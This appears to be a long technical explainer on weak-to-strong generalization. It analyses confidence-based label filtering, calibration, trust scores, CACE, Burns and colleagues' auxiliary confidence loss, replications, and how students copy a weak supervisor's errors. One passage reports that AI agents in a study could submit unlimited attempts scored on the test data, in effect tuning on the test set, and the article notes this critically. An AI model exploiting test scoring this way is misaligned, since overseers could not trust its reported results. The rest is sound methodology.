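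The two classes are equally common in the two-Gaussian example with means 2 apart, standard deviations of 1 and β = 2. Moving the supervisor's boundary by 0.5 toward the positive class makes it label only 38% of examples positive. With a cutoff of 0.95 for both classes, positives make up just 24% of the labels that pass. The filter worsens the supervisor's bias, and the student could learn that positive answers are rare.

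The positive labels that pass are 99% correct, compared with 95% of the negative ones, so there is room to admit more positives. Lowering the positive cutoff to 0.72 gives equal numbers of positive and negative labels, with both classes about 95% correct. One can calculate this cutoff before training, and nothing the student learns later changes it.

Burns and colleagues applied their cutoff within each class, and their language datasets were approximately balanced. Choosing the same percentage of each predicted class would not have fixed the skew in the example above, because 20% of a 38:62 split is still a 38:62 split. Choosing equal numbers from each class would fix it, but only because the true classes are equally common. If one class is rare, choosing equal numbers admits doubtful labels for that class, much as FlexMatch did with the rarer digits in SVHN. One can tell which case applies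 by using a small labeled sample to estimate how common each class is.

### Calibration becomes something to measure once

A fixed supervisor makes calibration much easier. In self-labeling, the relation between confidence and accuracy changes as the learner trains, so any measurement of it soon goes out of date. A fixed supervisor's confidence-to-accuracy curve stays the same as long as the data do. One can run the supervisor on labeled examples it didn't train on and measure how accurate its labels are above each possible confidence cutoff.

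*Trust Functions* includes a procedure of this kind, with its own reliability scores in place of the supervisor's confidence. For each possible cutoff θ, it takes the n(θ) labeled examples that pass and calculates

$$U(\theta)=\hat r(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}}$$

Here r̂(θ) is the share of those examples with a wrong weak label, and the square root is a safety margin for the small sample. For a cutoff chosen in advance, the true share of wrong labels is below U(θ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The procedure picks the lowest cutoff for which U(θ) is at most the acceptable error rate. With a limit of 10%, it chose a cutoff of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the unlabeled pool, and the actual error rate stayed under the limit. Because the procedure compares many cutoffs on the same sample, the guaranteed probability is somewhat lower than 1 − δ.

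If 5% of the passing labels are wrong, the limit is 10% and δ is 0.05, the formula requires about 600 labeled examples above the cutoff. If only 16.1% of examples pass, that means labeling around 3,700 in total. This is a lot for a setting that is supposed to lack true labels, and training the student on them directly might work better. The formula is very cautious, though, and an exact binomial calculation needs only a little over 100 passing examples, or roughly 700 labeled in total.

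A measured curve shows how clean the labels above a cutoff will be, but not which cutoff produces the best student. In the test by Burns and colleagues, the labels were well-calibrated, yet the filter still stopped helping. Finding the best cutoff for the student requires training students with a few different cutoffs and comparing them on labeled examples.

Calibration also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to filter out wrong labels because it is the same for every label. A badly calibrated score can still rank labels well. On mathematics problems, the scores in *Trust Functions* were off by 11 to 14 percentage points on average, yet a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 83% to 84% of the time.

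### Scores that rank labels better than confidence

*Trust Functions* trains a small scoring network on questions with known answers. The network uses the internal activations at the last word of the supervisor's answer to predict whether that answer is right. For general-knowledge questions, it learned from one multiple-choice benchmark and scored answers on five others.

The experiments also give a cleaner test of confidence filtering than the one by Burns and colleagues. Every method selects the same number of labels, so the confident labels don't have to make up for being fewer. The confidence here is the average log-probability that the supervisor gave to the words of its answer. The table shows the student's accuracy in a selection of the experiments, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

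| Task | Supervisor → student | Random labels | Most confident labels | Highest trust scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1 → 13 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6 → 14 | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 → 4 | 19.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6 → 4 | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6 → 14 | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% |

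On general knowledge, training on confident labels instead of random ones changed each of the eight students' scores by at most 0.4 points. So losing data can't be the only reason confidence filters give disappointing results. On chess, confident labels beat random ones for all but the largest Qwen3 student, in one case by almost 10 points. Labels chosen by asking the supervisor to state its confidence in words did even worse, falling below random labels for four of the five Qwen3 chess students.

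The trust scores usually did better than either form of confidence. On general knowledge, students trained using them were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of the eight comparisons and significantly better in one. I think this is fairly strong evidence that supervisors' internal activations contain information about correctness that isn't reflected in their confidence. However, the trust scores require labeled source data. They transferred well between multiple-choice benchmarks but were less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

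### Using low-confidence labels without discarding them

A cutoff uses confidence crudely because it gives each label a weight of either 0 or 1. After finding that confident preference labels worked best, Afzali and colleagues kept all the labels and weighted each one by the annotator's confidence. The weight is 2p − 1, where p is the annotator's confidence in the preferred answer, so it rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1.

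Calibration matters more for weighting labels by confidence than for choosing the top 30%. Rescaling a two-way classifier's scores leaves the top 30% the same but changes the weights. A label with a confidence of 0.80 has a weight of 0.60. If an overconfident annotator gave the same label 0.97, the weight would be 0.94, and the method would be close to ordinary training on all the labels. Since the annotator is fixed, one can correct its overconfidence before computing the weights.

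Xu and colleagues also keep every label, but use a different loss for the least confident ones. Before training, they find the confidence below which a chosen percentage of the weak labels falls, trying 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Labels above this cutoff get ordinary cross-entropy, and those below it get reverse cross-entropy. They call the combination confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, or CACE. For a weak label that gives "correct" a probability y and a student that gives it p, the two losses are

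$$\mathrm{CE}=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=-p\log y-(1-p)\log(1-y)$$

With y = 0.55, cross-entropy is lowest when the student also outputs 0.55, so it trains the student to be as uncertain as the supervisor. The slope of the reverse loss with respect to p is log((1−y)/y), which is about −0.20 at every value of p, so this loss keeps pushing the student toward a definite "correct". The push is weak compared with y = 0.95, where the slope would be about −2.94. The reverse loss therefore treats an uncertain label as weak evidence for its more likely answer, which helps if the supervisor is right more often than not even when it is unsure.

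CACE beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons on two preference datasets, but by less than one point in ten of them. The largest gain was from 66.03% to 69.20%, with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student. CACE's scores are the best of its four percentage settings, which biases them upward and could account for some of the small gains.

The cutoff doesn't seem to add much. Xu and colleagues also tried symmetric cross-entropy, an older loss that applies both CE and RCE to every label, with no threshold. It beat CACE in five of the 12 comparisons and was usually close in the others. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from using RCE, and less from choosing which labels receive it.

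### Following the student's progress has no clear purpose left

None of these methods depends on the student's progress. CACE sets its percentile before training, the trust scores are final once the supervisor has answered, and Afzali and colleagues compute each weight once. The student's progress can't improve a fixed supervisor's labels, so a cutoff that followed it would only keep more or fewer labels from the same ranked list.

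Changing the cutoff during training could still help if the student benefits from seeing the labels in a certain order. In the study by Wen and colleagues, Claude agents found a method that trains the student on the more confident half of the weak labels for two passes, then on all of the labels for three more passes at half the learning rate. Its PGR on chat preferences was 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the best human-tuned method.

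That is the most encouraging result for a changing cutoff on a fixed supervisor's confidence, but it isn't evidence for a learner-status threshold. The switch comes at a preset time, regardless of what the student has learned. It also increases the number of labels, whereas FreeMatch's rising cutoff would reduce it. The score reflects the whole recipe, including the lower learning rate, so it's unclear how much the order of the labels contributed. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test data, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in essence turned the test set into a validation set.

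Another of the agents' methods suggests that the most confident labels may not be the best ones to start with. It selects half of the labels using four signals, one of which scores labels highest when the supervisor's confidence is about 0.89. The reasoning is that extremely confident labels may reflect a shortcut the supervisor has learned. The method had a PGR of 0.75, but this may be mostly due to the other three signals, which measure how well each label fits the strong model's own representations.

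## The auxiliary confidence loss: a threshold on the student's own predictions

Since a fixed supervisor's labels never change, a method that is meant to benefit from the student's progress has to put the student's own predictions into the targets. Burns and colleagues do this with their auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student on the weak label and also on its own current answer, turned into a definite yes or no. For a yes-or-no question x, the loss is

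$$L_{\text{conf}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big),\qquad \hat f_t(x)=\mathbb{1}[f(x)>t]$$

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", f_w(x) is the weak label, and CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and a target. The hardened prediction f̂_t(x) is 1 if f(x) is above the threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own answer counts.

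Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so averaging the two losses is the same as averaging the two targets:

$$L_{\text{conf}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\;(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

The second form is easier to reason about because each example has a single target between the weak label and the student's hardened answer.

The idea of mixing a given label with the model's own prediction comes from work on noisy labels. Burns and colleagues relate their loss to the "bootstrapping" method of Reed and colleagues (2014), which is a different method from the chain of ever larger models that Burns and colleagues also call bootstrapping. They also relate the loss to Lee's pseudo-labels and to the conditional entropy minimization of Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), which rewards a model for making definite predictions on unlabeled data. In semi-supervised learning, a few true labels keep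 this reward from reinforcing arbitrary answers, but weak-to-strong training has only the weak labels to do this.

### One update

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's prediction is 0.7 and α is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the hardened prediction is 1, and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on this target raises the student's prediction, whereas training on the weak label alone would lower it toward 0.3.

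The size of the push is also easy to calculate. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's raw score is the prediction minus the target, so the push on that score is proportional to the target minus the prediction. For a student at 0.7, the pushes are:

| Weak label | Weak label only | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.275 |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.05 | +0.125 |
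| 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.175 | +0.0625 |

At α = 0.75, even a nearly certain "no" from the supervisor leaves the student slightly more confident in "yes". At α = 0.5, a weak label of 0.3 lowers the student's confidence, but only to the target of 0.65, which is still a "yes".

This effect requires hardening. If the second target were the student's unrounded prediction, held fixed during the update, that part of the push would be 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the student would learn from the weak label alone, but more slowly.

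### When a weak label can overturn the student

To see how much power the weak label keeps, treat each example alone, with a threshold of 0.5 and a fixed α, and let the student's prediction settle. If the student currently answers "yes", its target is (1−α)f_w + α. The answer survives if this target is above 0.5, which means

$$f_w>\frac{0.5-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

By the same reasoning, a "no" survives if the weak label is below 0.5/(1−α). The table gives both limits:

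| α | A student's "yes" survives if the weak label is above | A student's "no" survives if the weak label is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

When the weak label falls between the two limits, the student keeps its current answer. At α = 0.2, this happens only when the supervisor is quite unsure. Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label strictly between 0 and 1 can overturn the student's answer. The weak label then affects only how confident the student becomes. At α = 0.75, for example, every "yes" settles between 0.75 and 1.

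When α is below 0.5, the supervisor's calibration affects which of the student's answers it can overturn. For example, halving the supervisor's raw scores changes a weak label of 0.30 to about 0.40. Both labels mean "no", but at α = 0.2 the 0.30 label would overturn a "yes" from the student and the 0.40 label wouldn't.

A real student uses the same weights for every example, so training on other examples can still move its prediction on one example across the threshold. The calculation treats the loss on each example separately, so a network won't follow it exactly.

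#### Why α has to start low

Burns and colleagues increase α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This warm-up matters because the student's first predictions have little to do with the task. The student is a language model with its usual output layer replaced by a two-way classifier, initialized with the weights the model used to write "0" and "1". Its first predictions therefore depend on which digit the model would be more likely to write after the text. If α were 0.75 from the start, the loss would reinforce these nearly arbitrary predictions, and no single weak label could overturn them.

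With the warm-up, the student starts by training on the weak labels alone. In the earlier 625-step run, the warm-up lasts 125 steps. If the maximum is 0.75, α passes 0.2 at about step 33 and 0.5 at about step 83, when the student has seen around 2,700 of the 10,000 examples. By the time it reaches the rest, their weak labels have too little weight to reverse its answers. The earliest weak labels may therefore have an outsized effect, because they largely determine which answers the student later reinforces.

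This transfer of control helps if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the examples, and their accuracies are a_s for the student and a_w for the supervisor, the student is right in the following share of disagreements:

$$q=\frac12+\frac{a_s-a_w}{2d}$$

If a student is 80% accurate, its supervisor is 70% accurate, and they disagree on 20% of examples, the student is right in 75% of the disagreements, so keeping its answers is a good policy. If the student is 71% accurate and they disagree on 10% of examples, it is right in only 55% of the disagreements. If the student is less accurate than the supervisor when α reaches 0.5, the loss preserves more wrong answers than right ones where they disagree.

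The auxiliary confidence loss relies on a student that improves, but it doesn't measure the improvement. The value of α follows a preset schedule based on the step count, so it would rise in the same way if the student had learned nothing.

### The threshold chooses a side and keeps every example

The threshold t changes during training. Burns and colleagues set it to the median of each batch, so that exactly half of the predictions are above it. Like a learner-status threshold, it adapts and comes from the learner's own predictions. But while a FreeMatch cutoff determines which examples the learner trains on, the confidence loss keeps every example and uses t to turn each prediction into a 0 or a 1.

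A batch of eight shows the difference. Suppose the student's probabilities of "yes" are first 0.30, 0.38, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.70. Later in training, the raw scores have grown tenfold and the predictions are 0.00, 0.01, 0.08, 0.31, 0.69, 0.92, 0.99 and 1.00. FreeMatch's cutoff follows the learner's average confidence, so the batch average can stand in for it here:

| | Early | Late |
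|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Examples with confidence above the mean | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Median prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Examples in the confidence loss | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Hardened to "yes" and to "no" | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

The average confidence rises by 0.30, but the median stays the same because the predictions have moved away from it equally on both sides. Each example gets the same hardened answer as before. The median contains no information about how much the student has learned, or even how confident it is.

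The median shifts when the student leans toward one answer overall. If the early student's raw scores all increase by 1, its eight predictions become 0.54, 0.62, 0.68, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.86. With a threshold of 0.5, the loss would harden all eight to "yes" and reinforce the lean. With the median as the threshold, which rises to 0.73, the lower four still become "no". This prevents the student from satisfying the confidence term by giving the same answer to everything.

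The two kinds of threshold also treat uncertain examples in opposite ways. FixMatch would skip a prediction of 0.52, because self-labeling methods train on the learner's answer only once the learner is confident. The confidence loss, with a threshold of 0.5, hardens that prediction to 1, which pushes the student to become more confident in whichever answer it currently leans toward. The push is strongest near the threshold. The student's own answer contributes α times 0.48 at a prediction of 0.52, but only α times 0.02 at 0.98.

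#### The assumption that the classes are balanced

Hardening half of every batch to "yes" makes sense if about half of the true answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues say this, and they recommend computing the class shares from the weak model's predictions when the data is unbalanced or has more than two classes. The assumption was close to correct in their own experiments because, whenever one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the classes were equal. Doing this requires true labels, so in a real application one would also have to estimate the balance.

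Even with balanced data, the rule adds some noise. A random batch of 32 contains exactly 16 examples of each class only about 14% of the time, and the count of each class differs from 16 by an average of 2.2. So even if a student ranked every true "yes" above every true "no", about 7% of its hardened answers would be wrong. These errors fall on the examples closest to the middle of the ranking, and their share shrinks in larger batches.

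Unbalanced data is a bigger problem. If only 20% of the true answers are "yes", a median threshold wrongly labels at least 30% of all examples "yes", however good the student is. Estimating the class shares from the weak labels helps only if the supervisor gets them roughly right. The biased two-Gaussian supervisor from the previous section labeled 38% of examples positive when 50% were. With that estimate, even a student that ranked every example correctly would get the wrong hardened answer on 12% of them, and the supervisor's bias would enter a part of the loss that is supposed to be independent of it.

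Burns and colleagues found that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most model pairs and datasets, and improved results significantly in a few settings. This is consistent with balancing being a safeguard against a bias toward one class that most students don't develop. It also suggests that the typical gain comes mostly from mixing in the student's answers, and little from adapting the threshold.

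#### Descriptions of the threshold as a confidence cutoff

Because f(x) is the probability of "yes", a student that is 98% sure of "no" has f(x) = 0.02, which is below the threshold. The original formula still hardens this prediction, to 0. Later work sometimes describes the threshold as if it selected confident examples. Xu and colleagues write that the original method applies "a confidence threshold" to decide whether to harden a prediction, and that the median rule ensures that "only sufficiently confident predictions are considered for hardening".

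The two readings lead to different methods. If the threshold applied to confidence, the least confident half of the batch would receive no hardened answer. In the batch of eight, these would be the middle four predictions, which the original loss pushes hardest. Even this version would not follow the learner's progress, because a median always selects half of the batch.

Their formula also applies the warm-up to the weak-label loss instead of the student's own term. It multiplies the weak-label loss by a weight β and the student's own term by 1 − β, and β rises from 0 to 0.5 or 0.75. Under this formula, the student would start by training only on its own arbitrary answers, which the original warm-up prevents. The mistake may be in the write-up and not in the experiments, but someone implementing the formula would get the schedule backwards.

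### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler losses that push the student's probability p away from 0.5. One was −(p − 0.5)². The other was based on entropy and is printed as p log p + (1−p) log(1−p), but this expression is lowest at 0.5, so its sign has to be reversed for the loss to reward confidence. These losses helped in preliminary tests that trained only a linear classifier on the model's frozen representations, but these losses generally did less well than the main confidence loss when the team fine-tuned the whole model.

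A comparison of the pushes shows how the losses differ. With weight α, an entropy penalty pushes the raw score z by α·z·p(1−p), where z = log(p/(1−p)). The table leaves out the factor α and assumes a threshold of 0.5:

| Student's probability of "yes" | Push from the hardened answer | Push from the entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
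| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The entropy penalty has almost no effect on an undecided student and its strongest effect on one that is already fairly confident. The hardened answer pushes an undecided student toward the answer it slightly favors, and this effect fades as the student becomes more confident. The hardened version is therefore better if a strong student's slight leanings are often right, while the entropy penalty is safer if they are mostly noise.

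The simpler losses also failed when the training data was highly unbalanced or when the team didn't use the rebalancing procedure. This is expected, because a student can reduce either loss by becoming very confident in the same answer to every question.

Another alternative, the product confidence loss, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.99, the products are 0.297 for "yes" and 0.007 for "no", so the target for "yes" is about 0.977. This lowers the student's prediction very slightly, whereas plain training would pull it strongly toward 0.3.

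The target's odds are the student's odds multiplied by the supervisor's, so the target is above the student's prediction when the weak label is above 0.5 and below it otherwise. For an example treated alone, the supervisor therefore always determines which way the prediction moves. If the weak label is wrong, the student's confidence can slow the move toward it but not reverse it. This may be why the product loss beat plain training on both language tasks in the preliminary experiments but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

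Using the geometric mean of the probabilities gave no improvement over the product. The calculation suggests this is because, with a geometric mean, the prediction stops moving only when it equals the weak label, as in plain training, so the student just takes longer to reach it. The product loss has a practical advantage, since it needs no median and each example's target is independent of the rest of the batch. Burns and colleagues think it could work for tasks where the model generates text, while their balancing rule is practical only with few classes.

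EleutherAI tested a "confidence-window" loss that does admit or exclude examples by the student's confidence. It trains on the weak labels in the ordinary way but leaves out any example on which the student's confidence exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. If this limit allowed predictions between 0.2 and 0.8, all eight examples in the early batch above would stay in training, but only two in the late batch would.

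This is the reverse of FreeMatch, which leaves out examples the learner is unsure about. The reversal makes sense with a fixed supervisor because a confident student has less to gain from a weak label, and training on a label it disagrees with could undo a correct answer. The window protects the student's confident answers without reinforcing them. In the experiments, neither the window nor an entropy penalty was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.

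#### The theoretical case for a confident student

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for rewarding confidence. They bound the student's average loss on the true labels g as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(g,f_s)]\le\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(g,f_w)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RCE}(f_w,f_s)]+\mathbb{E}[H(f_s)]+\varepsilon$$

The paper's notation puts the target first. The student is f_s, and H is the entropy of its predictions. RCE is the reverse cross-entropy from the previous section, which is large when the student disagrees with the supervisor. The first term on the right is the supervisor's loss. Lower entropy reduces the bound, so the paper concludes that a confident student is more likely to outperform its supervisor and that the auxiliary confidence loss is consistent with this result.

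The weakness is in the last term, ε. It is zero when the student matches a particular average over the supervisors that could have produced it, and it can grow as the student moves away from that average. A student that confidently contradicts a good supervisor on everything has low entropy and a large disagreement term, but its true loss is very high. The inequality still holds because ε is large. The theorem therefore supports increasing confidence only when the student's predictions are already close to the average that makes ε zero, which training for confidence doesn't ensure.

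### How much the loss improves accuracy

The experiments that introduced the loss showed the largest gains. Burns and colleagues report that the loss raised the median PGR across 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A GPT-4 student with a roughly GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to GPT-3.5. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly all the gap even with the smallest supervisors.

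The team tuned its methods only on smaller models and on eight of the datasets, so the result for the largest student is unlikely to come from tuning on the same test. They also compared the loss with prompting on seven representative tasks. Prompting the largest models with five weakly labeled examples worked about as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss beat both.

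The benefit depends heavily on the gap between the two models. Smaller students trained with the loss did slightly worse than those trained on the weak labels alone. The loss also helped little or did harm on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with true labels. One possible explanation, based on the formula for disagreements, is that a student barely more accurate than its supervisor is right only slightly more often than the supervisor when they disagree, so protecting the student's answers gains little.

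The largest students also had the higher maximum α, so some of their advantage might come from the stronger loss rather than their size. A confident "no" from the supervisor can pull a student's "yes" down to just above the threshold when α is 0.5, but no lower than 0.75 when α is 0.75. Running all sizes with both settings would separate the two effects.

#### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the loss on the two models from its relabeling experiment, with Qwen1.5 as the supervisor and Llama 3 as the student. It set the maximum α to 0.5. Because it processed one example at a time, it used the median of the latest 32 predictions as the threshold.

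The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. A one-sided t-test on the differences gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. The researchers conclude that there is only weak evidence of a positive effect on a typical dataset.

The count of wins looks like stronger evidence than these tests. If the two losses were equally good, a particular one of them would win at least 16 of 21 comparisons by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Possibly the loss usually helps a little but occasionally hurts by more than it typically helps. The count is easy to over-interpret, though, because it ignores the size of the differences, many of which may be tiny.

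EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true "yes" gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true "no". This depends only on how the student ranks the examples. A student that leans toward "yes" on every example can have a perfect AUC but poor accuracy, so AUC would not show any benefit from correcting that lean. The experiment does test whether the student's own answers improve its ranking.

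The modest result is consistent with the original one. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall in the original study's range of model sizes, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, and found that the original gains there were also small. Burns and colleagues note that, in their experience, their public code, which uses somewhat different settings from the paper, produces qualitatively similar results with large gaps in model size and several random seeds. A replication with one run and two models of similar size could therefore easily find no effect. The effect at the largest gap still needs independent confirmation with a much stronger student.

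#### Results on preference data

Xu and colleagues also tested the auxiliary confidence loss in their 12 comparisons on preference data. It beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six on HH-RLHF, by between 0.04 and 1.70 percentage points. On CAI-Harmless, where accuracy was already between 93% and 97%, it did better in one comparison and worse in five. The confidence loss scores are the best from six settings of the weight and warm-up, so the comparison favours it. If the experiments used the reversed formula, their schedule also differed from the original.

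In the same experiments, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in the same seven comparisons. It trains the student only on the weak labels, never on its own answers. Like the confidence loss, it pushes the student toward definite predictions when the supervisor is unsure. On HH-RLHF, where the right answer is often unclear, this push may matter more than whether the student can disagree with its supervisor.

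## When the student's rising confidence is not rising accuracy

The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student partly on its own answers, so it depends on the third premise behind learner-status thresholds, that labels become more accurate as confidence rises. A strong student's confidence can rise because it learns the task, which makes its answers more accurate. It can also rise because the student learns the supervisor's errors or because the loss rewards confidence, and neither of these improves accuracy.

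### One confidence curve, three explanations

Suppose a supervisor gives definite yes-or-no labels and 70% of them are right. A student that has learned the task but can't predict the supervisor's mistakes gets the label "yes" on 70% of the questions whose true answer is yes. Its cross-entropy on those questions is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, so all its answers are right but its confidence is only 0.70. If it then learns which questions the supervisor gets wrong, it can predict every one of the supervisor's labels, and its confidence rises to 1.00 while its accuracy falls to 70%.

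Over a training run, this student's average confidence could climb from 0.50 to 0.70 as it recovers the task, and then to 1.00 as it learns the errors. Its accuracy would rise in the first phase and fall in the second, but a FreeMatch cutoff based on its confidence would keep rising through both.

The effect is smaller when the weak labels are probabilities, but the perfect imitator is still more confident than the student that knows the task. If a calibrated supervisor has a confidence of 0.70 on every question, the imitator settles at 0.70 and the student that knows the task at 0.58.

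The confidence loss itself raises confidence further. With definite weak labels and α = 0.75, the average target for the student that can do the task is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 = 0.925, so its confidence rises from 0.70 to about 0.93 without any answer changing. The loss also raises the confidence of a student that gets many questions wrong.

In training, the three causes would look like this:

| Why confidence rises | True accuracy | Agreement where the supervisor is right | Agreement where the supervisor is wrong |
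|---|---|---|---|
| The student recovers the task | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| The student learns the supervisor's errors | Stalls or falls | Stays high | Rises |
| The loss rewards confidence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Filling in any of these columns requires true labels. Researchers have them in experiments, but someone relying on a weak supervisor would have few or none.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

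Burns and colleagues tracked true accuracy during training. When the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data once. The student was learning errors that recur across examples. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular training examples, can't explain a fall on the first pass.

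To measure how much training too long hurt the student, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used true labels to pick the best stopping point, which it calls cheating because a real application wouldn't have them. On the chat-preference task, this improved performance gap recovered (PGR) by around 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it beat the final model by 15 points and stopping by the weak labels by 10, so stopping by the weak labels avoided only about a third of the loss. This makes sense because held-out weak labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, so a student that learns those errors scores better on them.

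The confidence loss reduced the problem. At large gaps on the language tasks, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points under plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. Some of those 5 points may not be real, since the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements tends to be too high.

The results of these experiments show accuracy falling but don't include the student's confidence. We infer that confidence keeps rising as accuracy falls, because the loss rewards the student for predicting the weak labels more closely. Plotting both curves would be an easy way to check this.

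EleutherAI offers this explanation for the shape of the accuracy curve. The supervisor's heuristics predict the weak labels better than the truth does, so the training data favor the heuristics. The pretrained student is initially biased toward the truth, or at least toward whatever is most salient to it. On this view, early training draws out what the student learned in pretraining, and later training supplies enough evidence to override that initial bias.

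### How many mistakes the student copies

A student's agreement with its supervisor measures how much it imitates the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that, under plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions, the student has copied a mistake on at least 10% of questions, which is at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

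For yes-or-no questions, a short formula connects agreement with accuracy. Let A be the overall agreement, a_s and a_w the accuracies of the student and the supervisor, and e the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student copies. Then

$$a_s-A=(1-a_w)(1-2e)$$

The student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor exactly when it copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues observed this in a few of the settings where the confidence loss worked best. The loss lowered agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong, as expected if the student is recovering the task. If the loss had only increased confidence, agreement wouldn't have changed.

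Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them and trained without early stopping. Yet accuracy falls most clearly when the gap between student and supervisor is large, probably because a much stronger student has more correct answers that copying can replace with wrong ones. If the student is 85% accurate early in training and its supervisor is 60% accurate, copying another quarter of the supervisor's mistakes lowers the student's accuracy by 10 points. A student that starts near its supervisor's level can copy the same share while still improving elsewhere.

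### Equal accuracy, different errors

How easily the student can learn the supervisor's errors matters as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using simple classifiers on the internal representations of one language model. The supervisor used only some of the model's features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor.

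A second version of the experiment replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones, keeping the accuracy of the labels the same. The student was substantially more accurate than these labels, because random errors largely cancel out. A third version added random errors to the labels of an imperfect supervisor. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels, so the student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

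They also fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels with identical accuracy. One set contained the real errors of a weak model. In others, the wrong labels fell on random questions, on the longest questions, or on those where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident. With the weak model's errors, students often generalized well at first and learned the errors later. They learned errors on the longest questions much faster, presumably because length is an easy pattern to pick up. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

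These cases would be hard to separate with a confidence threshold. When the errors follow an easy rule, the student quickly learns to predict the wrong labels, and its confidence in them can rise as fast as its confidence in the right ones.

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003 under plain training and 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss helped on several tasks, but the average PGR with it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

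The warm-up may explain why the loss had so little effect. Training starts with the weak labels alone, and a student can learn to repeat an answer from the prompt in very few steps. By the time the loss gives much weight to the student's own predictions, they may already match the supervisor's, and the loss then reinforces them. Burns and colleagues consider easy imitation a serious concern for future systems, which may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

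### What research on noisy labels suggests

Research on noisy labels deals with a similar situation, in which the training labels are fixed and some are wrong. Researchers have often observed that networks fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses this to decide which examples to keep. It trains two networks side by side, and each passes the other the examples on which its own loss is smallest. The share of examples they keep starts at 100% and falls over the first several passes through the data until it matches the estimated share of correct labels. If an estimated 30% of the labels are wrong, it falls to 70%.

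Early-learning regularization, which Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on the same pattern but keeps all the examples. It pulls the network's predictions toward a running average of its earlier ones, which makes wrong labels harder to learn.

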